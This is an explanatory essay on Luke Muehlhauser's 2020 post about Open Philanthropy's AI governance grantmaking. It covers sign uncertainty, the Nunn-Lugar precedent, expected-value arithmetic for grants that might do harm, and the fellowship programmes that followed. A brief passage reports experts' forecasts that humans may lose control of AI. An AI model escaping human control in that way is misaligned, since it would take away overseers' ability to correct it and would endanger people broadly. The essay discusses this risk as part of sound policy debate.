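# Luke Muehlhauser's "Our AI governance grantmaking so far" (2020): choosing what to fund before knowing which policies help

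## What the post says and why it was written

In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a blog post of December 2020, Luke Muehlhauser considered what a funder should do about AI policy when it cannot tell which policies help. Muehlhauser led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, an American funder. He favored spending mostly on research that could make it easier to tell which policies help, and on people and institutions that would be able to act once it was easier. He thought a funder should push for a specific policy goal only after concluding that reaching it would do good on balance, and in 2020 he had reached that conclusion about very few goals.

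Muehlhauser worried that a campaign could do harm even if it succeeded. For example, winning stricter AI rules in the United States and Europe might raise the risk of catastrophe if development shifted to states with lower safety standards. He calls this problem "sign uncertainty," which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

### The funder and the author

Open Philanthropy dates the post to 8 December 2020 in *Research & Updates*, the index of its publications. The text is consistent with that date, because Muehlhauser calls Joe Biden President-Elect, a title Biden held only between the November election and the January inauguration.

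Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025) recommended more than $200 million in grants in 2020, according to Holden Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*. Karnofsky, one of its founders, lists the risks of advanced AI alongside pandemic preparedness, criminal justice reform, farm animal welfare, scientific research and several other causes. Governance was only part of the AI work. Open Philanthropy also funded technical research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend.

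Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the funder's own account from 2025, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen recall that few philanthropists took an interest at the time. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but Berger and Oehlsen admit that there were not many obvious ways to improve the outcome. To convey this uncertainty, they quote the 2020 post by Muehlhauser, whom they describe as program director for AI governance and policy.

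By 2020 the funder had explained some of its priorities in technical alignment but had published little about governance. Muehlhauser wrote the post to fill that gap and to account for the grants. He opens with a story from the end of the Cold War, explains why policy goals are hard to judge and what he funds as a result, and then recommends other people's work he has found useful. A footnote lists 37 grants since 2015, 17 of them from 2020. Seven months later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), a follow-up for readers who already knew the ideas behind the funding, he remarked that he had written the earlier post for a general audience. That may be why so much of its reasoning is in its 24 footnotes.

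### Four terms

Muehlhauser uses "AI governance" broadly, for the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. He does not mean only governments, so a company's rule about when to release a model counts as much as a statute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines the term similarly, but as the study or practice of systems that govern AI or *should* govern it. Muehlhauser's definition has no "should", so it includes anything that changes AI's effect on society, for better or worse. He wanted to fund both research into what good governance would look like and what he calls practice and influence, which is getting companies and governments to adopt the good ideas.

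"Transformative AI" is software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a far higher bar than people usually set when they talk about transformative technologies or a "fourth industrial revolution". But the definition is based only on a system's effects, so a system could qualify without matching human intelligence.

Muehlhauser uses nuclear command and control to show how wide the category of transformative AI is. Suppose the United States and Russia automated key parts of how they decide on and order a nuclear strike, using a few AI systems with narrow, limited capabilities. If those systems were the main cause of an accidental large-scale nuclear war, their effect would be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and they would count as transformative. He hopes that this is very unlikely. If a modest system in the wrong place can be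 transformative, nobody can list in advance the systems that need governing. Muehlhauser calls it an open empirical question which architectures and capabilities would have such extreme effects, and finding out is one of the things he wanted to fund.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy's AI programme was in the part of its portfolio based on this view, which affects even the choice of catastrophes to worry about. In a footnote, Muehlhauser warns that the nuclear example may not be typical of the risks Open Philanthropy would focus on, because philanthropic money may have little effect on that risk and because even a larger nuclear war might not matter much from a longtermist perspective. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord on the second point. Many readers will find that point hard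 to accept, but it shows how demanding the longtermist standard is, since a law that plainly helps for ten years could still fail to meet it.

Muehlhauser did not require grantees to be longtermists or to have any interest in transformative AI, so long as their work had a decent chance of improving how things turn out. He expected much of the work he funded to deal with immediate problems. Allan Dafoe likewise argued, in a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that AI governance is worth investing in whether one's concern is present-day policy or the long term.

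The last term is hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Venture capitalists invest on the same principle. It suits a funder who thinks the stakes are enormous and cannot tell beforehand which projects will succeed, but it works best when a failed project loses only money. Muehlhauser concedes that the approach can tolerate many more grants that achieve nothing than grants that do harm, and he feared harmful grants more in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas.

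### The Nunn-Lugar example

The post opens with a Cold War example of a philanthropic hit. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, over 600 metric tons of fissile material and more than a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force, for which Ash Carter of Harvard and others wrote *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a report on how control of the arsenal might break down. Shortly before it came out, Carnegie's president arranged for the authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect". Carter helped the senators' staff draft a bill, and the Nunn-Lugar Act became law before the end of the year, providing hundreds of millions of dollars and scientific help for decommissioning Soviet weapons.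 Muehlhauser says that by 2013 the programme had dismantled or eliminated over 7,616 nuclear warheads, along with 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites.

The warhead figure needs a small correction. The number matches the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but the scorecard lists the 7,616 warheads as "deactivated", about 82% of the target for 2018. The 498 "sites" are missile silos. *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, the official history, also uses "deactivated". Benjamin Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, had already used the looser phrase "dismantling or elimination" for an earlier tally. It also quotes a former Carnegie officer, who describes how American contractors separated warheads from their missiles and moved the warheads to secure sites in Russia. Removing a warhead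 from its missile doesn't dismantle it, but this is still a large achievement for a programme meant to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, and the correction does little to weaken Muehlhauser's point.

In footnote 14, Muehlhauser says his point is only that governing a technology can have a very large effect, and specifically that it can reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. He is not suggesting that the risks from AI resemble the risk of "loose nukes", or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority. At the end of the post he acknowledges that he may never fund anything in AI governance with as much impact, but he accepts the gamble because the stakes are so high.

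The Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum in California, credits the whole approach to a Harvard and Stanford team working in 1990–91 with private philanthropic money. Soskis gives a more careful account, in which the foundations' share of the credit is less clear. Nunn had come back from Moscow in the late summer of 1991 already worried about the arsenal. That autumn he and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed an aid package and had to withdraw it. When Carter gave his briefing six days later, on 19 November, the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan. Soviet officials had meanwhile come to Washington to ask for help in person, among them the deputy minister of atomic energy, who appealed to a group of senators.

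After the briefings, however, several senators who had opposed the first package supported the second, and the Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8 before the end of November. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate turn so abruptly. It turned partly because the bill now had a Republican sponsor and partly because of Carter's analysis, which he repeated to 16 senators over breakfast. Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. On that reading, the grants helped the law pass sooner, at a time when speed mattered a great deal. That is a smaller achievement than the simple version of the story implies, but still a substantial one for a foundation.

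### How far the example carries over to AI

The foundations could fund a quick response because the experts were already there before the crisis. Muehlhauser starts the story in 1991, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012) starts it in 1983, when the foundation launched a programme on avoiding nuclear war. Its grants were meant to fill gaps in knowledge about US-Soviet relations and to strengthen the American institutions that studied them. MacArthur gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million in 1989 for related research. By the time the Soviet Union began to break up, Carter and his colleague William Perry of Stanford had often met Nunn and Lugar at meetings that Carnegie sponsored. A former Harvard staff member, whom Soskis quotes from a later dissertation, thought that without those relationships the researchers and the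 legislators might never have connected. Carter and Perry later took senior posts at the Pentagon, where Carter was responsible for the Nunn-Lugar programme.

The remedy was also clear, at least in outline: count, guard and move the weapons, and destroy what could be destroyed. The first package failed because the White House gave it little support and it looked like foreign aid to an old enemy. Nothing in Soskis's account suggests that senators feared guarding warheads would make a catastrophe more likely. They knew it would help but disagreed about whether to pay for it.

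Neither condition held for AI in 2020. GovAI, an Oxford-based research group and one of Muehlhauser's main grantees, had a core team of nine researchers that year, with 21 affiliates and collaborators. Muehlhauser observed that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. He thought their reasons were understandable: the issues are speculative, lie beyond most planning horizons, and may be impossible to forecast even roughly. On remedies, he could not say whether faster AI progress would be good or bad, a more basic doubt than any Nunn and Lugar had to resolve.

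Carnegie in 1991, with a report in hand and two senators to brief, is a poor model for an AI funder in 2020, and Carnegie in 1983 is a better one. In 1983 it did not know that the Soviet Union would collapse, and it paid for knowledge and working relationships that proved useful in a crisis nobody had planned for. This reading of the example supports Muehlhauser's actual practice, which leaned heavily towards research and people, better than his own version does. But an AI funder has less to build on, because Carnegie set out to revitalise a field of study that already existed.

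The evidence for this part of the story is also limited. Soskis found that the early years of funding were the least well covered. Many of his sources mention that the foundations seeded the field, but not in enough detail to show how the grants shaped it. And Muehlhauser picked the case because it worked. It shows that patient funding can produce huge benefits, but one success doesn't show how often such funding achieves nothing, and a hits-based funder needs at least a rough estimate of that.

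### What the post did not rule out

Readers sometimes oversimplify the post as saying that a funder should stay out of policy and build up the field because nobody knows which policies help. The funder's later summary encourages this reading. Berger and Oehlsen write that, given the uncertainty, Open Philanthropy concentrated on academic research, institutions to investigate policy responses, and training for people who wanted to work on the problem. They do not list advocacy.

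Muehlhauser says he tends to fund four kinds of work, one of which is "research and advocacy" for goals he has come to think will improve the expected outcome. His main example is high assurance, meaning strong grounds for confidence that an advanced AI system is safe and will behave as intended. He wanted more work on methods for achieving it, and wider awareness of how difficult it is. To this end he funded two pieces of work from 2020, one by Andrew Lohn and one by the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy and colleagues. Open Philanthropy also supported Lohn's research at the RAND Corporation. Muehlhauser also paid for training and advice for governments and companies, including a seminar series for congressional staff at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank.

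Muehlhauser says little about why high assurance would pass his test when stricter regulation did not. The likely reason is that better ways of checking whether a system is safe are useful to both regulators and companies, whether AI arrives quickly or slowly. However, convincing tests could also make a government more willing to put AI into weapons. Muehlhauser asked only that a goal look good on balance, and he grants that even the work he most admired typically left some doubt about whether its overall effect was good.

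In another footnote, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy had no concrete set of such goals in 2020 because its expectations about how any of them would affect transformative AI were still "in a great deal of flux". He did not publish a list of specific policies until 2023.

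## How to judge a policy goal that might do harm

Most of Muehlhauser's doubts in 2020 were about what he called "intermediate goals". *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy later commissioned from the think tank Rethink Priorities, defines these as goals for reducing extreme AI risk that are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. A comparable goal in global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines, which is narrower than saving lives but leaves open which laboratory to fund. In AI policy, licensing the development of the most capable models would be an intermediate goal, and hiring lawyers to draft the licensing bill would be an intervention.

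"Sign uncertainty" means not knowing whether a goal's effect would be positive or negative. This is different from doubting whether anyone can achieve the goal, because a more talented grantee may help when a goal is hard to reach but does more damage when the goal is harmful.

### Two examples from the post

Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe is one goal that might do harm. Muehlhauser leaves the case for it implicit, presumably because it is familiar: rules make companies test their systems and hold back the dangerous ones, so a catastrophe becomes less likely. But rules also raise the cost of development in the countries that adopt them, which might drive it to states that are less careful and, Muehlhauser adds, tend to cooperate less. That would happen only if developers in those states were close enough behind to take the lead and the regulating countries failed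 to persuade those states to adopt similar rules. Both conditions depend on international politics and industry, so even a very well-drafted law could make a catastrophe more likely.

His other example is speeding up AI development across the board. Faster economic growth might make politics more "positive-sum", meaning that one group can gain without another losing, and countries would then have less reason to fight. But faster development also leaves less time to develop, test and deploy the technical and political solutions that transformative AI will need. Both effects could easily be real, so proving that one exists doesn't show whether faster development would help overall. Someone has to estimate which effect is larger, and in 2020 the technology did not yet exist.

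People were still arguing about this in late 2026, often over whether to pause. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, during which companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more reliable and secure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, objected that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". A few days later Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His objection is partly about timing, which suggests that whether a goal helps or harms can change from one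 year to the next.

### The arithmetic of a possible harm

In footnote 19, Muehlhauser uses two imaginary grants of $1 million to calculate how a risk of harm affects a grant's value. The safe grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

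The risky grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. Although it is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, its expected value is half that of the safe grant. Muehlhauser adds that this is just normal cost-benefit analysis.

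The risky grant may not be worth making even though twenty units is better than nothing, because the money has other uses. Open Philanthropy aims to recommend only grants above some threshold of expected benefit per dollar. If a grant falls short, Open Philanthropy would rather spend the money on something better, perhaps in another field, or save it for later. Muehlhauser called the traditional threshold the "100x bar" in 2020. In his 2021 follow-up, posted as lukeprog, he said it was now more like 1000x. Longtermist grants had a different threshold, which Open Philanthropy was still working out.

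To extend Muehlhauser's example, suppose the threshold is $40,000 a unit and the chance of a benefit stays at 40% while the chance of harm rises.

| Chance of harm | Chance of nothing | Expected value | Cost per unit | Meets a $40,000 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (safe grant) | 60% | 40 units | $25,000 | Yes |
| 10% | 50% | 30 units | $33,333 | Yes |
| 15% | 45% | 25 units | $40,000 | Only just |
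| 20% (risky grant) | 40% | 20 units | $50,000 | No |
| 30% | 30% | 10 units | $100,000 | No |
| 40% | 20% | 0 units | No finite cost | No |

Each percentage point of harm removes one unit. At 40% the good and the harm cancel out, so the grant is worth nothing on average even though it will probably have a very large effect.

Suppose the funder could find out, before paying, whether the risky grant would do harm. It would make the grant only in the 80% of cases where it wouldn't, and the grant's expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. Without this information, the funder would spend its $1 million elsewhere and get 25 units at the threshold price. With it, the funder would get 45 units on average, 40 from the grant and 5 from spending the money elsewhere when the grant would do harm. The difference of 20 units is worth $800,000 at the threshold price, so the funder could reasonably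 pay up to that much for the information. The same information about the safe grant would be worth nothing, because that grant could not do harm.

This helps explain why research on goals came first in Muehlhauser's list of what he funded. One answer could also guide every later grant that pursued the same goal. Real research is less reliable. If a study gave the right answer 70% of the time, and the funder made the grant only when the study cleared it, the study would be worth about $260,000. A study that could not change the funder's mind would be worth nothing, however accurate it was.

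### What the arithmetic leaves out

Declining counts as zero in the calculation because every other outcome is measured against it, but declining still carries risk. If stricter regulation would have prevented a catastrophe, a funder that stayed out has helped to leave the danger in place. The calculation includes this loss, since a funder that declines gives up the 40% chance of a benefit. Funders misuse expected value when they treat any doubt about whether a policy would help or harm as a reason to do nothing.

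Waiting can also reduce a grant's benefit. If the research took so long that the benefit of the risky grant fell from 100 units to 50, knowing whether it would help or harm would yield 0.4 × 50 = 20 units, no more than the funder would have got by paying at once without knowing. The funder would still save some money in the bad cases, but would lose most of the advantage of waiting. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore put less weight on waiting for clarity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes alignment researcher Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

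Funders face the same problem when they pay for research and training. Muehlhauser acknowledges in footnote 20 that even grants for technical alignment work carry some uncertainty about whether they help or harm, though he had met it more often in governance. A study of which AI capabilities matter most might help a regulator, but it could also help a government that wants to build them first. People can also take their skills elsewhere. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz describes how Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu went from Epoch AI, which the post calls an AI safety organization, to founding Mechanize, a company that plans to help automate labor. Research grants can still do harm, but their worst cases are probably milder than those of campaigns for a law, because a report isn't binding.

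Footnote 19 also makes the possible harm the same size as the possible benefit, which may be too optimistic. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. In *Counterproductive altruism*, which Muehlhauser cites, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue that the reasons for believing this can also support a belief in projects that do correspondingly enormous harm. Suppose the risky grant has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm instead of a 20% chance of doing 100. Its value falls to 40 − 50 = −10 units. But adding a 5% chance of 1,000 extra units of benefit would bring its value back to 40, so the decision depends on rare outcomes that nobody can estimate well. Kokotajlo took the risk of harm seriously but still eventually chose a side, and he now wants AI companies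 to slow down.

The hardest objection to answer is that the probabilities are guesses. In the table, a grant passes with a 10% chance of harm and fails with a 20% chance, and nobody can tell which of those is closer to the truth for something like a licensing law. Muehlhauser gives no probabilities for any real goal, so an outsider cannot check his conclusion that most of them fall short. His arithmetic is a good explanation of why a funder should care whether a policy would help or harm, but it is much less useful for working out which it would do.

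### Attempts to find out which goals are good

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had struggled for about six years to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted. Muehlhauser blamed three bottlenecks. First, there were very few suitable people. He guessed that a few thousand in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and only some of them had the skills and interests for AI governance. Second, nobody knew clearly enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. Third, the research that might settle this was hard to hand to people who did not think about the long run, mostly because their outlook would lead them to approach the question differently. In a minority of cases the research might also spread dangerous information.

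These problems made each other worse. Muehlhauser didn't know which goals were good, so he needed researchers to find out, and he thought this work required people from the group that was already too small. If he had known, he could have funded anyone who pursued those goals well, whatever they thought of longtermism.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus, even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because more people had become experienced enough to hold views. It had been easier to find consensus on how to prepare for pandemics, another of Open Philanthropy's concerns. The funder did not need experts to agree before it spent heavily on a goal, but he took their disagreement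 as evidence that the questions were hard to resolve. A small amount of research had helped, such as forecasts of when advanced AI might arrive and studies of the semiconductor supply chain.

In the comments, weeatquince, a reader who had helped governments make long-term decisions, said that almost nobody had tried this kind of work and that it looked reasonably tractable. The reader had expected to find published lists of plausible goals, scenario plans and tabletop exercises, but had found very few. When the reader asked people in the field about research gaps, they repeatedly replied that nobody was doing this work or that another organization should do it. The reader also proposed the goal of making sure that people with influence over AI are well equipped to make good decisions when it matters, and derived specific policies from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces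 buy AI software.

Muehlhauser agreed two days later that not much of this work was going on at any given time, but said that people had done a fair amount of it in private over the years. It had usually failed to convince anyone who wasn't already sympathetic to its conclusions, he said. People disagreed even about the goal of making governments better informed, though sometimes they objected that it wouldn't matter much rather than that it would do harm. The reader was still surprised by the lack of progress and asked for more of the work to be public.

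The reader had the better case on publication. If a private analysis fails to persuade, outsiders cannot tell whether the question was too hard or the analysis was poor, and the next researcher may have to start again. *Components of strategic clarity*, an essay on long-term AI governance, describes a field in which many researchers did not know what others were working on or what assumptions lay behind it. But publishing would not by itself remove Muehlhauser's difficulty, because people who disagree about how AI will develop can read the same analysis and still reach opposite conclusions about regulation.

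The Rethink Priorities survey was a more systematic attempt. Open Philanthropy had a $612,185 contract with the think tank for AI governance research that might inform its grantmaking. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it had reason to think were knowledgeable, and 107 replied. It asked them how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, which other goals they would suggest, and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage transformative AI and get good outcomes that last. The remaining questions covered the risk of catastrophe and the likely date of transformative AI.

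MichaelA and MaxRa (2023) announced the survey in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* but did not include the findings. Readers at first had to request access to a folder. Since July 2023 anyone with the link has been able to open it, but the authors still expect readers to follow a policy on sharing the contents. The survey is therefore more useful within the field than as evidence in a public argument. In a comment on the Rethink Priorities announcement, one of the authors regretted that the survey came before ChatGPT and other events that had opened new opportunities for policy, and warned that its list of goals might now seem to have odd omissions. At least two training programs nevertheless put the report on their reading lists.

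A survey can't show whether a policy goal would help or harm if the experts haven't worked that out themselves. Agreement is easier to find on narrower questions. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), GovAI researchers asked 92 experts about 50 statements on what leading AI companies should do, and 51 responded. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues report overwhelming support for many of the practices, including risk assessments before a model's release and outside audits. But agreement that a careful company should do these things doesn't show that a government should require them, and Muehlhauser feared that government rules might push development abroad. In a broader survey of 350 experts, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found agreement on almost nothing except that nobody is ready to govern the AI that may be coming.

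Other researchers have tried to avoid the guesses by looking for policies that would help in many possible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making, a method in which analysts test a strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to find where it fails. CFG's *AI preparedness* uses five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and identifies twenty European policy options that perform well in all of them. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, compare nine broad plans for getting safely through the arrival of powerful AI. Better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable under almost all of them, but increasing America's lead over China conflicts with the plans that try to preserve an international balance of power.

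This test is more practical than the one in footnote 19 because it needs no exact probabilities. It still depends on which futures an analyst includes and how strictly they judge the results. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommended 23 policies to the United States. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh traced proposals through scenarios, concluded that some attractive proposals did not hold up, and was confident enough to recommend two.

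## What to fund, and what career to choose, while the answer is unclear

Muehlhauser made grants before he had better ways of judging goals, and his post lists 37 of them. In 2021 he suggested what people could do with their careers under the same uncertainty.

### Four kinds of grant

Some of the grants paid for research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and which policy goals would help. Muehlhauser's example is GovAI. The grants followed its founder, Allan Dafoe, with one to Yale for his work in 2017, one to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, and one for GovAI itself in 2020. GovAI's researchers later ran the 2023 survey on what leading AI companies should do.

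He also funded work toward the few goals he already thought were good, mainly high assurance. He paid for Lohn's research and supported Flournoy's work through a grant to WestExec, a consulting firm she co-founded. Unlike his other grants, these required him to decide first that a goal was worth reaching.

Open Philanthropy made field-building grants to find capable people who cared about the problem and help them work on it. It paid for scholarships and supported 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, including on AI policy. Muehlhauser adds in a footnote that a field also needs things like institutions, professional networks and ways for people to show that they are qualified.

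The remaining grants paid for training and advice for governments and companies. The main example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Another is the Wilson Center, which taught congressional staff. Muehlhauser wanted officials to be better informed about issues such as technological competition between great powers.

The four kinds overlap. Muehlhauser gives GovAI as an example of both research and field-building. He mentions CSET only under advice, but it also produced the studies of the semiconductor supply chain that he found helpful. Advice can also have uncertain effects. A government that learns where a rival's chips come from also learns where it could cut off the supply. Doing so might slow a dangerous project or make the rival less willing to cooperate.

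### Where the grants went

In footnote 23, Open Philanthropy gives a rough guess of how much of each grant supported AI governance, because many grantees also did other work. This table shows the number of entries by year.

| Year | Grants | Over 90% governance | 35–90% | Under 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
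| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 22 | 4 | 11 |

Muehlhauser warns that annual spending varied a lot with how much time the staff had and which opportunities they found, so the jump in 2020 may not mark a sudden expansion. The number of grants is also a poor guide to the amount of money. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Muehlhauser put that grant in the middle band, so between $10.5 million and $27 million of it would count as governance spending.

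Of the 22 grants that were almost entirely for governance, 11 were for the work of a named person. Five organizations received 19 of the 37 grants: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center and 80,000 Hours. Both facts are what one would expect if the funder could find few suitable people and kept returning to those it trusted. This concentration also made the portfolio less diverse than 37 grants might suggest, because grantees who know one another and share a funder may make the same mistakes.

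None of these grants resulted from Muehlhauser's 2020 post, which described an existing practice. Open Philanthropy first funded 80,000 Hours in 2018 and CSET in 2019. CSET's later successes are therefore evidence about that practice rather than about the post's influence.

### Career advice under the same uncertainty

In 2021 Muehlhauser gave career advice to longtermists interested in AI governance. He called most of the advice fairly tentative and hoped some readers would think the problem through and choose quite differently.

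He began with learning. People who don't know which policies would help can't choose a job by its likely effect on policy. They should therefore give more weight to what the job would teach them, including what they are good at, and to whether the skills and contacts would be useful elsewhere.

He then suggested building credibility through "many years of dedicated service" while continuing to study the problem. If it later becomes clear which policies help, someone with a good reputation inside a government or company can help get them adopted. In the meantime, they learn what officials and executives are able to do, which helps them judge policy goals.

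The patience was supposed to prove useful in an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years when people might make the decisions that matter most for how transformative AI turns out. Muehlhauser guessed that if one came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by companies with enormous computing power, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps by a few semiconductor firms. He gave no argument for these guesses, and he acknowledged that many of the most important decisions might come before the crunch.

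People could also help others enter the field. This fits well with a long career, since senior jobs often come with the power to hire.

Muehlhauser was most cautious about research into which goals are good, because earlier attempts, including his own, had achieved so little. He advised most people to prepare first by studying many subjects, talking at length with experienced researchers, and working in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Otherwise, they could take a narrow question that someone more experienced had already identified as important.

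Muehlhauser does not discuss the drawbacks of this advice. He told newcomers to spend years on other things before attempting this research, though the field was already short of such researchers. Someone who stays quiet for ten years to protect a reputation may also find it hard to speak up later, or may come to share their employer's view of what is reasonable. The advice works best for people who can tell when they have prepared enough, and Muehlhauser gave little guidance on how to judge this.

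### From a fellowship to the Horizon Institute

For readers considering a career in US policy, Muehlhauser recommended the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The idea for it came from CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI, was on CSET's founding team and was helping it hire in 2019. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that many applicants knew the technology very well but had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He wanted to send the technical applicants somewhere for training but found very few programs.

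Open Philanthropy was CSET's main funder, so Zwetsloot already knew Open Philanthropy's staff a little. He had never run a nonprofit, and they agreed to host the fellowship while he tried it out. The CSET funding had put him in a position to notice a gap and propose the next grant. Carnegie's grants in the 1980s also created relationships that proved useful later.

Open Philanthropy supported 15 fellows in the first class, who started work in summer 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. They included an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia, a physician and a lawyer who specialized in nuclear and biological weapons. Open Philanthropy put the cost at $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including payments to some host organizations and the expense of running the program.

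The fellowship then became the main program of an independent nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. When Zwetsloot described it in 2023, fellows began with about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy is made and how to write for policymakers. They then talked to possible hosts, and once they matched with one, Horizon paid them to work there full time for a year or two.

Zwetsloot had always intended Open Philanthropy to be one funder among several. According to Granted AI, a website that compiles tax filings, Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The other three foundations listed gave about $210,000 combined. The list omits the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, which the Chronicle names as a supporter, but it suggests that Horizon still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, its first backer.

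The Horizon Institute for Public Service has grown quickly. It says in a job advertisement that it has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in the 2026 class. Over 90% of former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government, according to its call for 2027 applicants, which Binghamton University reposted as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

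### What the alumni figures leave open

A high rate of fellows staying in policy is a good sign, but it partly reflects whom Horizon admits. Zwetsloot said the program has to select people willing to live on public-sector salaries in the long run, and he kept fellows' pay modest partly for that reason. Many such people would probably have gone into policy anyway.

Suppose 60 of every 100 fellows would have entered policy without the program. If 90 are in policy jobs afterwards, the program has added 30 careers. At the first class's cost per fellow, each additional career would cost about $638,000, compared with about $213,000 if none of the 90 would have entered policy otherwise. Horizon could narrow this range by tracking applicants who just missed a place.

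Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation written when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, has some evidence on this question. The evaluators interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. All those who had finished by then were still in policy or public service, but the evaluators thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. People who have just received a prestigious fellowship are also likely to speak well of it.

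Even a reliable count of added careers would not show whether policy had improved. Without the fellow, an office might have hired someone equally good, or the fellow might have helped write a bad rule. The clearest benefit Zwetsloot mentioned had nothing to do with AI. A fellow helped run the health department's program of free COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. He expected many of the other benefits to be vaguer and to take longer.

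### The dispute over fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had helped unveil a plan for licensing AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Lazzaro notes that the arrangement is legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or the federal government.

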